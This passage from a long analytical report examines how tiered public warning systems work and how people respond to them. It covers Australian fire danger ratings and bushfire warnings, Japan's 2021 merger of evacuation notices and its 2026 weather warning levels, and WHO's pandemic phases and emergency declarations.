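A white bar below "moderate" indicates *No Rating*, for days when a community does not need to do anything. *The Australian Fire Danger Rating System*, by the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience (AIDR), explains that fires can still occur on such days but are unlikely to threaten communities. The bar gives the scale an explicit way to show that there is no alert, which the US terrorism colour code never had in practice. However, "No Rating" could sound as if nobody had assessed the danger.

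Whether people believe a roadside sign depends on its upkeep. Focus-group participants had seen low ratings on very hot days and suspected that officials rarely changed the signs or that someone had tampered with them. In Katherine, in the Northern Territory, a participant said the red on the signs had faded to pink. The few people who deliberately ignored ratings often did so because the arrow had not moved for a long time, although the weather had clearly changed. The agencies now recommend putting the date and time of the last update on the signs, but this is optional.

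### What has happened since

The *Fire Danger Ratings* page of Victoria's Country Fire Authority still listed the same four levels and calls to action in August 2026. No published evaluation appears to show whether people understand the new scale better than the old one or act on it more often. There have been chances to find out, including a statewide fire emergency in Victoria in February 2024. Repeating the 2018 survey would at least show whether more people now know what to do at the middle levels.

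The evidence about the forecasts behind the ratings is better. The old system relied on models of fire in forest and grass, while the new one has eight models for different kinds of vegetation. In a trial of a prototype during the 2017–18 fire season, 71 people from fire and land agencies recorded how real fires behaved, and experts assigned each fire to a danger category. Hollis and colleagues report that the prototype forecast the right category 56 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the old system. When the prototype was wrong, its forecast was more often too high than too low. The agencies have since modified it, so these figures do not measure the accuracy of today's ratings.

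Overestimates matter because of the cry-wolf effect. A column in The New Daily (2023) argued that the more often forecasters predict a catastrophe that does not come, the less seriously people will take the word, but it presented no measurements of this effect. A catastrophic rating on a day without fire is not strictly a false alarm, because the rating does not predict a fire, but it will look like one to the half of the public who think it does.

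The most useful evidence on whether people obey the top level comes from the old scale. The International Association of Wildland Fire (IAWF) describes a study of people in New South Wales who had received warnings of catastrophic fire danger. Of these people, 88 per cent found the warnings easy to understand, and 63 per cent discussed the threat with family, friends or neighbours. Yet most did not intend to leave before a fire started. Some planned to wait until one did, and others planned to stay and defend their homes.

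People may wait even at the top of a scale if they expect another warning to follow. A rating comes before any fire, and residents know that agencies will issue separate warnings if one starts. For someone who relies on those warnings, "catastrophic" is in effect an intermediate tier. An instruction to leave because of a forecast is also a large demand, since the household loses a day or more and will usually come home to an undamaged house.

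A very strong top label may also make the level beneath it seem safer than it is. The same study suggested that some people underestimate the risk on days below catastrophic. In PreventionWeb's *Australia*, the state's fire commissioner, Shane Fitzsimmons, stresses that fires can threaten homes and lives on those days too.

### People who needed more levels

A minority in the focus groups still wanted five or six levels, especially in places with many pastoralists or larger Indigenous populations. They wanted the scale to allow for restrictions on work and for cultural burning, the Indigenous practice of managing land with fire. Metrix advised the agencies to limit the effect on these groups if they reduced the number of levels.

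Their request is reasonable. A commuter can treat two mild days the same way, but someone planning a burn needs to know whether a fire will spread gently or may escape control on each day. A farmer may have to stop using machinery well before a neighbour in town has any reason to prepare to leave.

The agencies dealt with part of this problem by giving fire managers their own finer scale, with up to six categories. These categories underlie the Fire Behaviour Index, the number that determines the public rating. In forests, fires in the lowest category mostly go out by themselves. The second category covers typical conditions for planned burning, and the sixth means a high probability of loss of life and property. The system's designers put the boundaries where fire crews would need a different strategy or where the likely consequences change. Britain's terrorism scales also give security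 staff and the public different information.

AIDR says the index also helps with harvesting rules and burning plans, and that its detail reduces unnecessary restrictions. The index could meet many of the minority's needs without adding levels to the roadside sign. It is unclear how many pastoralists and Indigenous fire practitioners use it, or whether it suits the decisions they make.

### Warnings for fires already burning

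Once a fire has started, the agencies use a separate scale of three levels, which the National Bushfire Warnings Taskforce defined in 2009. "Advice" means that a fire has started but there is no immediate danger. "Watch and Act" means that conditions are changing and people need to start protecting themselves now. "Emergency Warning" means that they are in danger and must act immediately.

Waiting for the top level of this scale can be fatal, because by then it may be too late to leave. The taskforce drafted messages according to how soon the fire would arrive. In its drafts for a catastrophic day, people with two to six hours left should leave at once if the path was clear, and people with less than two hours should seek shelter from the fire's heat, which would kill them.

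"Watch and Act" is a poor name for a level at which people may need to leave. In US weather alerts, a "watch" concerns something that may happen, so people can reasonably just monitor it, but the Australian label joins that word to an instruction to act. A royal commission said that the name caused confusion and asked, "could it mean 'wait and see' or 'act now'?" (The New Daily, 2020). More than two-thirds of the focus-group participants in 2018 found the name contradictory, according to *Using community voice to build a new national warnings system for Australia*, which reports the warnings part of the Metrix research.

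The middle label looks less unusual in light of the 2018 survey. Respondents said which actions people should take at each level of several scales, and the national results are in the New South Wales report.

| Scale | Share who knew the right action, from lowest level to highest |
|---|---|
| Bushfire warnings (Advice, Watch and Act, Emergency Warning) | 56%, 53%, 57% |
| Floods (minor, moderate, major) | 52%, 47%, 57% |
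| Cyclones (categories 1 to 5) | 55%, 49%, 48%, 48%, 60% |
| Fire danger ratings (six levels in four bands) | 56%, 24%, 33%, 72% |

In every row, people knew less about the middle of the scale than about either end. For the bushfire warnings the drop was much smaller than for the fire danger ratings, with knowledge of "Watch and Act" only three points below "Advice" and four below "Emergency Warning". The larger problem is that at each level of the bushfire warnings, over two-fifths of people did not know what to do. The term "flood warning" did worse despite its plain wording, with only 22 per cent of people choosing the right action.

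The survey and focus group findings may both be correct. People notice the contradiction in "Watch and Act" when they examine the phrase, but those choosing actions from a list may assume that the middle level calls for something moderate. Many respondents were probably guessing, since *Multi Hazard Warnings*, another report from the project, puts prompted awareness of bushfire warnings at 44 per cent, less than half the figure for the ratings. In Moree, New South Wales, most participants confused the two scales and thought the fire danger rating meant they should "watch and act".

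### Can an added instruction fix the label?

In the 2019 survey, people had no clear favourite among the names for the lower two warning levels, although wording based on "act" seemed to work best for the middle one. The researchers concluded that if agencies kept "Watch and Act", the public might misunderstand it unless they added further messages. In 2020 they surveyed another 5,407 people about the middle name and the best order for the parts of a warning.

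The fire agencies kept the name "Watch and Act", which they and broadcasters already know. The Australian Warning System, their national scheme for several hazards, uses the same three levels. Each warning combines the level and location with an *action statement*, a short instruction such as "prepare to leave", which can change with the fire. In Victoria, Times News Group gives the middle level as "Warning (Watch & Act)" and explains that people need to act now to protect themselves and their families. Japan dealt with a similar confusion in 2021 by abolishing one of two evacuation notices.

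Action statements are a sensible remedy because they give the instruction that the label "Watch and Act" lacks, but the evidence for them is mostly that people like them. Respondents to the 2019 survey preferred messages about action to messages that only gave information, but did not agree on the exact wording. A proper test would show one group the label alone and another group the label with an instruction, then compare what they decide to do.

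Even when a warning includes an instruction, some people may get only the label. A neighbour may pass on just the words "Watch and Act", or a listener may tune in too late to hear the rest. If one warning at this level says "prepare to leave" and the next says "leave now", people who act on the level alone will not notice that the advice has changed.

Participants thought three warning levels suited fires, floods and cyclones, but they regarded extreme heat and severe storms as a normal part of life and preferred a warning for these that was either on or off. The project also examined, apparently for the first time, how to announce that a danger was easing. "Reduced threat" was the participants' most popular choice, at 47 per cent, and only 20 per cent chose "all clear". Avoiding "all clear" seems wise for bushfires, since a fire that has passed a house can leave burning trees and blocked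 roads behind it.

Instructions can also be ambiguous. During the Sampson Flat fire in South Australia in 2015 and the Reedy Creek Swamp fire in New South Wales in 2018, some residents did not understand the message "take shelter". They interpreted it as anything from "wait and see" to "leave now". The royal commission later reported almost the same two readings of "Watch and Act". An instruction will help only if it specifies where to go and when, for example "leave now for the showground by the northern road".

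## Japan's evacuation levels, 2019 to 2026

Until 2021, a Japanese mayor who wanted residents to leave before a flood or landslide could issue an *evacuation advisory* (*hinan kankoku*), then a firmer *evacuation order* (*hinan shiji*) if the danger grew. Officials intended residents to leave at the advisory. But in a survey after a 2019 typhoon, more people said they would leave at the order than at the advisory, and the government then abolished the advisory. This is probably the clearest evidence from outside the laboratory that putting a mild notice before a firm one can make people wait.

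### How one level came to hold two notices

A 1961 law let mayors advise or order residents to leave. In 2005, after ten typhoons struck Japan in a single year, the government published guidelines on what each notice meant. People who could travel normally were to set out when the advisory was issued. If an order followed, those already on their way were to finish the journey at once, and those still at home were to leave immediately or, if there was no time, do the minimum needed to stay alive. The order was therefore a final warning to people who should already have left. This history comes from the Cabinet Office's *令和元年台風第19号等を踏まえた避難情報及び広域避難等のあり方について* (2020), the final report of a working group on evacuation notices.

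Under an even earlier notice, "evacuation preparation information", elderly people and others who needed extra time were to leave, and everyone else was to get ready. During floods in 2016, staff at a care home for the elderly did not take the right action because they had not understood what the notice meant. In January 2017 the government added "elderly people start evacuating" to the notice's name. It also added "(emergency)" to the name of the order, so that people could tell it from the advisory.

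In July 2018, record rain in western Japan killed more than 200 people. Local governments in the worst-hit prefectures had issued advisories beforehand, but only about 0.5 per cent of people in the areas concerned went to shelters, according to the Cabinet Office's *Future Challenges Concerning Evacuation*. That figure leaves out anyone who went to a relative's house or moved upstairs, so it understates how many people sought safety. Even so, a government working group concluded that residents received many kinds of information but could not connect them to an action. New guidelines in March 2019 arranged the notices in five numbered levels.

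| Level | Notice from 2019 | What people should do | Change in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early notice from the weather agency | Stay alert | None |
| 2 | Weather advisory | Check shelters and routes | None |
| 3 | "Prepare to evacuate; elderly people start evacuating" | Elderly people and others who need time leave; the rest prepare | Renamed "Evacuation of the elderly" |
| 4 | Evacuation advisory, sometimes followed by an evacuation order | Everyone leaves | Evacuation order only, at the advisory's earlier moment |
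| 5 | "Disaster has occurred" | Take the best action to protect life | Renamed "Emergency safety measures"; mayors can also use it when a disaster is imminent |

The weather agency issues levels 1 and 2, and municipalities issue the rest. The level 2 "weather advisory" is only a forecast, and its Japanese name does not resemble the name of the evacuation advisory.

The designers considered putting the advisory at level 4 and the order at level 5, but rejected this because both notices asked for the same action and people might wait for the second. Instead they put both in level 4 and planned to teach the public that level 4 meant "leave". They also told mayors that the order was optional and could be used to repeat or intensify the call. The scheme depended on people paying more attention to the number than to the two labels beneath it. In American storm forecasts, people who saw both a word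 and a level number seemed to rely on the word, which gives some reason to doubt that the Japanese public would follow the number.

### The survey after Typhoon Hagibis

The first serious test came in October 2019, when Typhoon Hagibis caused deaths and injuries across much of eastern Japan. From 11 to 13 January 2020, the government surveyed 3,078 members of a web panel in the municipalities with casualties (Cabinet Office, *住民向けアンケート結果*, 2020). About 91 per cent of respondents had heard of the levels, and 67 per cent of those said the levels made warnings clearer. But only 17.5 per cent of all respondents said they understood the system well enough to know, for example, at which level to leave.

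The survey then asked what a municipality wanted people to do when it issued each of the two level 4 notices.

| Answer | Evacuation advisory | Evacuation order |
|---|---|---|
| Start preparing to leave | 21.2% | 11.6% |
| It is not yet time to leave, but go voluntarily | 21.6% | 4.7% |
| It is time to leave; go promptly | 26.8% (correct) | 25.4% |
| The time to leave has passed; go promptly and take care | 10.1% | 24.5% (correct) |
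| A disaster is happening; act to save your life | 3.7% | 17.4% |
| Don't know | 16.6% | 16.4% |

About 43 per cent thought the advisory came before the proper time to leave. Only 17.7 per cent gave the official answer for both notices, a figure the government often quoted in the debate that followed. This figure overstates the public's confusion. The official answer for the order was that the time to leave had already passed, so the survey marked people wrong if they thought it was time to leave now, even though they would have done the right thing. If both answers that involve leaving promptly count as correct, 37 per cent understood the advisory and 50 per cent understood the order.

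Asked when they would leave, about 8 per cent of respondents chose level 3 or lower, 26.4 per cent the advisory, 40.0 per cent the order and 12.2 per cent level 5, while 13.2 per cent said they would not leave at all. More than half therefore planned to leave at the order or later. Under the 2019 guidelines mayors did not have to issue the order, so the largest group was waiting for a notice that might never come.

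Leaving late can be dangerous. Among respondents who left home during Hagibis, 113 of the 191 who went by car met danger on the way, such as a flooded road, as did 32 of the 45 who walked. About a third of those who left did so on 11 October, before the rain was very heavy.

The comparison between the two notices is fairly strong evidence because the same people considered both notices, which had the same level number. But respondents were stating intentions, and their answers cannot show how many of those waiting for the order would have left earlier if no order had existed. Nearly two-thirds of the panel were men, and fewer than 5 per cent were aged 70 or over. The survey also covered whole municipalities, so some of those who planned to stay may have done so rightly because they lived in safe places.

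The instruction for level 4, "everyone evacuates", was also a problem. 39.5 per cent thought it included people who were not in danger, and another 19.2 per cent did not know. The government later changed it to "everyone leaves dangerous places". People's knowledge of their own risk mattered too. Just over four in ten of those who had seen a hazard map and knew that their home was in a danger zone had left home or moved upstairs during the typhoon, compared with fewer than two in ten of those who had never seen a map. The two groups probably differ in other ways, but a clearer notice is unlikely to help much if people think it does not apply to them.

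### What the mayors wanted

In a December 2019 survey of municipal emergency departments, 68.4 per cent of 1,589 municipalities said that having two notices in level 4 confused residents, and 44.4 per cent said residents did not understand the difference between them. The Cabinet Office reported these figures in *避難情報に関する制度面での対応の方向性（案）について* (2020), a set of proposals for the working group.

In June 2020 the government also asked 130 mayors whether to merge the notices. Of the mayors, 108 had issued an advisory, but only 57 had issued an order. Those who favoured a merger said the system seemed to offer two moments to leave, which made it harder to act on either. They also said that residents saw no difference between being advised to leave and being ordered to, and that an advisory could suggest it was safe to wait for the order.

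The question was open-ended, and the government summarised the arguments without counting the mayors on each side. The anonymous replies in the Cabinet Office's *避難情報の改善に関する市町村長アンケート回答一覧表* show how divided the mayors were. One mayor's city had run its own survey, in which more people said they would leave at the order than at any other point (34.5 per cent). This mayor still doubted that a merger would help, because the city had issued an advisory during Hagibis before the rain was heavy and needed a way to repeat the call when the danger grew.

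Other mayors wanted to keep the order because they had seen it work. One said that during a flood with two peaks of rain, the number of evacuees rose when the city issued the order. Such reports are weaker evidence for having two notices than they seem. The evacuees may have been reacting to the river, or they may have put off leaving because they expected an order, in which case the second notice helped cause the delay that it then ended.

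A better argument for two notices was that some municipalities used them for different actions. One city told people to go to a shelter at the advisory and to move upstairs at the order, because by then the roads might be under water and anyone going to a shelter could drown. But this was a local practice, so newcomers from other cities might not know about it.

One mayor feared that a lower threshold for the order would leave the city under an order constantly, and another feared that repeated false alarms would make residents less willing to leave. A third city had issued an order in October 2017 when neighbouring municipalities had not. The local weather office said the order was appropriate, but city staff still favoured a single notice, partly because the media might later examine the timing. Officials who issue two notices have to justify both decisions.

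People disagreed about which notice sounded stronger. One mayor wanted to keep the advisory and drop the order, arguing that *shiji* (order) sounds less strict because it is an everyday word for an instruction, while *kankoku* (advisory) is a formal term for official guidance.

### The merger of 2021

The working group recommended keeping the evacuation order. Several members argued that if the government kept the evacuation advisory instead, people waiting for an order might never leave. Another member thought the advisory could also work, because years of publicity had taught people to leave when they heard it. The survey supported keeping the order, since more people intended to leave at the order than at the advisory.

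Parliament passed the change on 28 April 2021 and it took effect on 20 May, before the rainy season, according to the Cabinet Office's *Further Expansion of Disaster Management*. Mayors now issue the order when they would previously have issued the advisory. Without this earlier timing, removing the advisory would have delayed the first call to leave.

The design also does not depend on people knowing about it. Someone who has never heard of the merger, and who still plans to leave at the order, will now leave earlier. Many people do not follow such changes. In Wakayama City's *行政が発表する避難情報について*, a survey of residents after the merger, 43.6 per cent knew that the order had replaced the advisory, 26.1 per cent had heard something about it and 29.4 per cent did not know. Awareness was highest among people in their seventies, at about 61 per cent, but only about 44 per cent among those aged 80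 or over.

Level 5 now provides the more urgent notice that some mayors wanted. Under the 2019 rules, mayors could declare level 5 only once a disaster had occurred, and many said they could not confirm this in the middle of a storm. They can now also declare it when a disaster is imminent. According to the Cabinet Office's *Evacuation Action Countermeasures for Residents*, level 5 means that people should stop trying to reach a shelter and find the safest place in their own home or a nearby building. Every municipality now has the distinction that some had previously drawn between the advisory and the order.

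The working group left "evacuate" out of the level 5 wording so that nobody would set off for a shelter. It rejected "emergency danger avoidance" because that could also send people outdoors, and it dropped "best action to protect life" because "best" might suggest that a good option was still available. Many people had misunderstood the old wording. In the Hagibis survey, 45 per cent understood that they should move to a safer spot where they were, while 38 per cent thought they should go to a designated shelter.

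The group removed the word "prepare" from level 3. People need different amounts of time to get ready, so the group saw no reason to tell them all to start at the same time. It also feared that a name beginning with "prepare" hid the instruction for elderly people to leave. Other residents can still use level 3 to cancel a trip or leave early if they feel unsafe. The group decided not to call level 3 an order, partly because the weather warnings that prompt it are so frequent.

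### Would people now wait for level 5?

Some members of the working group worried that people would wait for level 5 before evacuating, which was one objection to having five levels. The group kept five because forecasts of rain and river levels already used five steps. It tried to limit the risk by drawing a bar between levels 4 and 5 on the official chart, with the message that everyone must evacuate by level 4.

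The mayor of Sanjo, a city in Niigata Prefecture, pointed out that the names were changing but the underlying criteria were not, so cities would issue level 5 when they would previously have issued the order. Whether the merger works depends on why people were waiting. Those who were waiting for the word "order" will leave earlier, because cities now issue it earlier, but those who were waiting for the last and most serious notice, whatever its name, will wait for level 5, when it may be too dangerous to travel. The 40 per cent who chose the order in the survey may include both groups. The 12 per cent who had already chosen level 5 probably belong mostly to the second group, and the bar on the chart is the only part of the change that offers them anything.

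The most direct check on the merger would be to repeat the January 2020 question with one notice at level 4 and see how the shares that chose the old advisory and the old order divide between levels 4 and 5. Death tolls are a poor substitute because they depend heavily on where the rain falls. Floods and debris flows killed many people in the summer of 2021, within months of the merger, and the Cabinet Office set up a new review of how residents evacuate and how municipalities issue notices, according to an article on the n-bouka fire-prevention site. These events justify further study but do not show that the merger failed.

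Timing also matters more when there is only one notice. On 23 September 2022, during Typhoon No. 15, Fukuroi City in Shizuoka Prefecture ordered the whole city to evacuate after confirming that rivers had overflowed. At 11.45 p.m. it declared level 5 for all 6,903 residents of two districts. People in those districts who planned to leave at the order had to travel in the evening, when some rivers were already over their banks. One case is not enough to establish whether mayors in general have become slower to act. But a mayor who is unsure can no longer begin with a milder notice, so some might delay an order when they would once have issued an advisory.

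### One action, one label

Japan's scale had five levels both before and after the merger, so the case does not in itself support having fewer levels. The problem was that level 4 had two labels for the same action. Merging them cut the number of labels from six to five without removing a distinct instruction. Each of the top three levels now has its own action: elderly people leave at level 3, everyone in danger leaves at level 4, and people stop travelling at level 5. Australia's "Watch and Act" has the opposite problem, because people read that one label as two instructions.

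Japan's experience also does not show that five is the right number of levels. The public has to do very little at Levels 1 and 2, and one mayor proposed removing them and renumbering the other three from 1. The Cabinet Office kept the existing numbers largely because people had begun to learn them.

By then the government had renamed or rearranged the notices in 2014, 2017, 2019 and 2021. Several mayors complained, and one wrote that residents felt as if someone had reset what they had learned. The working group accepted the point and recommended that the government stop reviewing the names for the time being, even after another major disaster, and concentrate on teaching people the existing ones. The municipal notices have stayed the same. The Cabinet Office's *避難情報等について* (2026) presents the guidelines of March 2026, which still list the three notices from 2021.

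### Level numbers on weather warnings

The weather agency's warnings, which often reach people before a municipality acts, also caused confusion. Their names varied by hazard, even when the danger was similar. A landslide risk could appear under a heavy rain warning or under "landslide disaster warning information", while floods and storm surges had their own terms. Residents had to work out which evacuation level each warning matched.

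On 28 May 2026 the agency and the land ministry began using one naming pattern for alerts about river floods, heavy rain, landslides and storm surges. Each alert now names the hazard and includes the level number, as News On Japan explains. Level 2 is an advisory, level 3 a warning and level 5 an emergency warning. The reform added a new category, coloured purple, for level 4. Jiji Press' *Japan to Switch to Revamped Weather Warning System* translates its name as "danger warning", while *Five-Level System Simplifies Disaster Information Sharing in Japan* (2026) calls it an "urgent warning". An English speaker who sees both names might take them for different alerts, but the level number shows that they are the same.

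The reform adds a consistent warning at the level where everyone should leave, which the old names lacked. But a resident may now receive a level 4 danger warning from the weather agency and, later, a level 4 evacuation order from the municipality. People who see the order as the real signal could wait for it after a danger warning, as they once did after an advisory. Officials seem aware of this, since they have told people not to wait for a formal order if conditions around them are becoming dangerous.

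The two notices may also cover different areas. In the 2020 survey, a mayor complained that the weather agency would announce a level for an entire municipality when only part of it had met the criteria. Because the announcement came before the city had made any decision, so many residents called the emergency office that they disrupted its work.

Typhoon Jangmi was the first large test of the new warnings, within a week of their introduction. News On Japan (2026) describes the response in Nachikatsuura, a coastal town in Wakayama Prefecture, on 2 and 3 June. The town used new forecasts of how conditions would develop over several hours, and issued its level 3 notice before the weather agency issued the matching warning. The mayor, Junichiro Hori, wanted people to move before dark even if the alarm proved false. Shelters were ready by mid-afternoon, and elderly residents began to arrive soon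 after. Some of them said the new system seemed to encourage people to act earlier.

The level 4 landslide warning came after midnight, and the town ordered two especially vulnerable districts to evacuate. Soon afterwards a resident called to say floodwater had cut off the way to the shelter. Firefighters found a safe route and brought the resident through about 30 minutes later. The town reported no major damage the next morning, though officials said it had been hard to make residents understand the new levels. The mayor's decision not to wait for the official warning probably helped the elderly people who left in daylight more than the new labels did.

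## The World Health Organization's pandemic phases and emergency declarations

The World Health Organization (WHO) addresses its disease alerts mainly to governments, which then decide what to do about borders, hospitals and vaccines. It has two alert systems for epidemics. One is a scale of phases for pandemic influenza, which WHO simplified after the swine flu pandemic of 2009. The other is a formal emergency declaration, which had no levels until September 2025, when new rules added a higher tier. Governments also spent years discussing a lower tier, but rejected it.

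### Six phases that measured spread

In 2009 the influenza scale had six phases.

| Phase | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people |
| 2 | An animal influenza virus is known to have infected people |
| 3 | The virus causes scattered cases or small clusters in people, without sustained spread |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community |
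| 5 | Sustained outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region |
| 6 | Sustained outbreaks in at least one country of another WHO region as well |

None of these conditions concerns how ill the virus makes people. The difference between phases 5 and 6 is purely geographical and depends on where WHO draws its regional borders.

A new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, appeared in North America in April 2009. WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April and to phase 5 two days later. It stayed there for six weeks, while the virus spread on other continents and several governments urged WHO to take severity into account. By the time WHO declared phase 6, on 11 June, 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases. In the same announcement, Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, said she expected the pandemic to be moderate, at least at first.

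Some governments, including Britain's, had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic, so declaring phase 6 also committed them to buying vaccine. Most infections turned out to be mild, and several countries had far more vaccine than they could use. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population.

Critics in the Council of Europe and the medical press accused WHO of exaggerating the threat and asked whether advisers with ties to vaccine companies had influenced its decisions. In 2011, a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of such influence, but it criticised the phases as needlessly complex and said WHO had lacked a consistent way to describe severity.

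Governments had reason to sign the contracts, because a vaccine takes months to make and a government that waits for good data on severity may lose its place in the queue. But the contracts committed them to a large purchase on the basis of a single label, without any check on how dangerous the virus was. A contract could instead have reserved factory capacity when the virus began to spread, and left the size of the order to be decided when the virus's severity was clearer.

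In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition) and told governments to base their measures on their own risk assessments. *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) calls this separation of national action from the global phases a "rollback", in which a backlash reduces an international body's authority. Britain similarly separates its terrorism threat levels from its response levels. WHO could now change its phase without committing anyone to buy vaccine, but the phase also gave governments less reason to act.

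### A declaration without levels

WHO's other system is based on the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country and allows the director-general to declare a *public health emergency of international concern*, or PHEIC. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) left this definition unchanged. The director-general consults the affected countries and takes advice from an expert committee.

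After declaring a PHEIC, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or isolating patients. Governments do not have to follow them. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them, so WHO has to review them regularly. The US colour code had no such requirement. The declaration of a PHEIC has no expiry date, and the one for COVID-19 lasted from January 2020 to May 2023.

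A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) can cover an outbreak in one country, several neighbouring countries or the whole world. WHO's independent oversight committee called this design very broad, according to Devex's *WHO's independent body recommends review to draw lessons from pandemic*. A health minister on another continent can learn from the label that an outbreak is serious, but not how likely it is to reach their country.

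### January 2020

The emergency committee met on 22 January 2020 to consider a new coronavirus spreading from Wuhan, China. Ravelo (2021) reports in *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* that the members split, citing limited information on how severe and transmissible the disease was. They were still divided when they met again the next day. Several thought it too early to declare an emergency, partly because the choice was all or nothing. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, declared one on 30 January, after a visit to China.

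This is the most direct evidence that having no intermediate tier can delay officials, since some of those involved gave it as a reason at the time. But in later interviews, members said they had also been unsure what counted as an "extraordinary event", and whether to judge by how far the disease had spread or how far it might spread. They would have faced similar questions about the threshold for a lower tier.

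The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which investigated the early response to COVID-19, concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. If so, the committee could have recommended a declaration that day under the existing rules, and clearer criteria might have prevented the eight-day delay without a new tier. In 2021, another committee that reviewed how the regulations had worked during the pandemic recommended that the experts not have to reach a consensus and that their report include dissenting views.

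### The stronger reaction to "pandemic"

Governments responded unevenly to the declaration of 30 January. The oversight committee said this raised questions about how seriously governments took a PHEIC, the highest alert WHO could issue under the regulations.

On 11 March, Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal force. The regulations did not mention it, as Health Policy Watch notes, and WHO's pandemic phases were for influenza. WHO's leaders had also played down its practical effect. Yet according to Zhang and Guo, the 2021 review committee observed that most countries substantially increased their response only after 11 March.

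This suggests that many governments treated the PHEIC as an intermediate tier, much as Japanese residents waited for an evacuation order after an advisory. They waited through the 41 days between the two announcements. The familiar word "pandemic" seems to have had more effect than a legal term whose abbreviation people pronounce as "fake". The review committee suggested changing the abbreviation to PHEMIC, but the amended regulations keep the old name.

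It is hard to establish how much the word "pandemic" achieved. By 11 March WHO had counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, and Italy had already locked down. Other governments would probably have introduced stricter measures that month whatever WHO called the disease. Zhang and Guo conclude that the pandemic declaration was necessary and effective, but the timing does not establish this. A better test would compare countries that reached the same stage of their epidemics on different dates, to see whether their measures followed local case numbers or WHO's announcement.

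### The argument over a lower alert

Supporters of an intermediate alert said it would let WHO warn governments before an event qualified as a global emergency, so they could prepare in proportion to the risk. Ravelo lists two further arguments from the 2021 review: the alert could help raise money, and countries might report outbreaks more openly if doing so did not lead straight to a PHEIC and the travel restrictions that often follow one.

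A milder label may not prevent travel restrictions, although the argument about openness is plausible. During COVID-19, governments mostly explained their restrictions by citing the novelty of the virus, how little anyone knew about it and the limits of their own health services. These reasons would also have applied under a lower alert.

Opponents doubted that another label would make governments act. The review committee pointed out that nobody had settled who would issue the alert or what WHO would have to do next. It also thought a lower alert could mislead if an event was still confined to one region but already needed the world's attention. Zhang and Guo add that it could create bureaucratic inertia and make a PHEIC seem less urgent. A lower alert would also be an obvious compromise for a divided committee, and members who had just issued one alert might be slow to reconvene for the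 next.

An intermediate tier also delays the full response. If the hypothetical operator from the earlier example could not restrict operations, it should shut down once the probability of disaster passes 30 per cent, rather than 62.5 per cent. Waiting makes sense only if staff carry out the restrictions. If they don't, the expected loss at a probability of 50 per cent is 50, compared with 30 for shutting down. The value of an intermediate health alert likewise depends on whether governments would act on it.

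When WHO declared mpox an emergency in 2024, experts said the declaration did little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to the affected countries quickly, according to Business Standard's *WHO declares global health emergency over Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda*. If a PHEIC can't get supplies to countries quickly, a weaker alert is unlikely to. But WHO could ask countries to do less under a weaker alert. In January 2020, a ministry unwilling to restrict travel might still have ordered tests and masks, and no one has tried requesting such orders under a formal alert.

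The review committee proposed something close to this without creating a formal tier. It wanted WHO to publish its rapid risk assessments more assertively, perhaps in a "World Alert and Response Notice", or WARN, that would tell countries how to stop an event from becoming a global crisis. WHO could issue this notice without a committee having to decide whether the event had crossed a legal threshold. But WHO already publishes a lot of outbreak information, so ministries could easily overlook one more notice.

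### What became of the proposal

The idea of an intermediate alert goes back at least to 2015, when a panel reviewing the response to Ebola in West Africa recommended one. A review committee endorsed the idea the following year, but WHO left it out of its later preparedness plan. The split over COVID-19 revived it, with Tedros suggesting a traffic-light system and the oversight committee encouraging countries to consider stepped alert levels.

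After the 2021 review opposed a formal tier, a working group still asked WHO's members to discuss whether intermediate or regional alerts were feasible, Devex reported. A regional alert would have let WHO declare an emergency in one part of the world. Critics replied that diseases do not follow WHO's regional boundaries, and that countries elsewhere might feel less obliged to help.

In 2022 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, set up a group to negotiate changes to the regulations. Countries submitted more than 300 proposals. Zhang and Guo trace how the negotiators scaled back the tier below a PHEIC. The group first considered a sequence of "public health alert", PHEIC and pandemic. A later draft replaced the public health alert with an "early action alert", defined as information and non-binding advice from the director-general. The text sent to the assembly in 2024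 retained only "enhanced action advice", and the relevant article of the version adopted on 1 June does not contain that phrase.

By the end, the proposed alert added little to the advice WHO could already give. The director-general can still warn governments about an event that falls short of a PHEIC, but WHO has no formal tier for such events.

### A higher tier instead

The same amendments created the *pandemic emergency*, a new tier above an ordinary PHEIC. They took effect on 19 September 2025, although 11 of the 196 countries bound by the regulations rejected them, according to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*.

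A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions. The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, is overwhelming their health systems, is causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies. For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough, so the director-general can declare an emergency before these effects occur. Unlike phase 6 in 2009, the definition takes some account of severity, because it includes the strain on health systems.

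When the assembly adopted the amendments, WHO's regional office for the Americas said the new tier was meant to trigger more effective international collaboration (PAHO, 2024). Under the amended articles on public health response, however, it triggers almost nothing that a PHEIC does not. Once any PHEIC is declared, WHO must assess needs for vaccines and other health products, support wider production and, if the manufacturer agrees, share technical files on a product within 30 days of a request. Countries also undertake to help, subject to their own laws and resources.

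The additional legal consequences are in a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025. Zhang and Guo expect a pandemic emergency to activate its provisions on research, technology transfer, procurement and the sharing of pathogens and benefits. But countries could not sign the treaty until they agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens, which they were still negotiating in February 2026, according to WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. Until the treaty takes effect, the new tier's main advantage is that its name includes the word "pandemic".

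Once the treaty applies, who receives supplies and who has to provide them may again depend on the label, as they did under the vaccine contracts of 2009. Governments would then have a financial interest in whether WHO uses it. Countries that would have to share could press the director-general to delay a declaration, while countries short of vaccine could press for a faster one.

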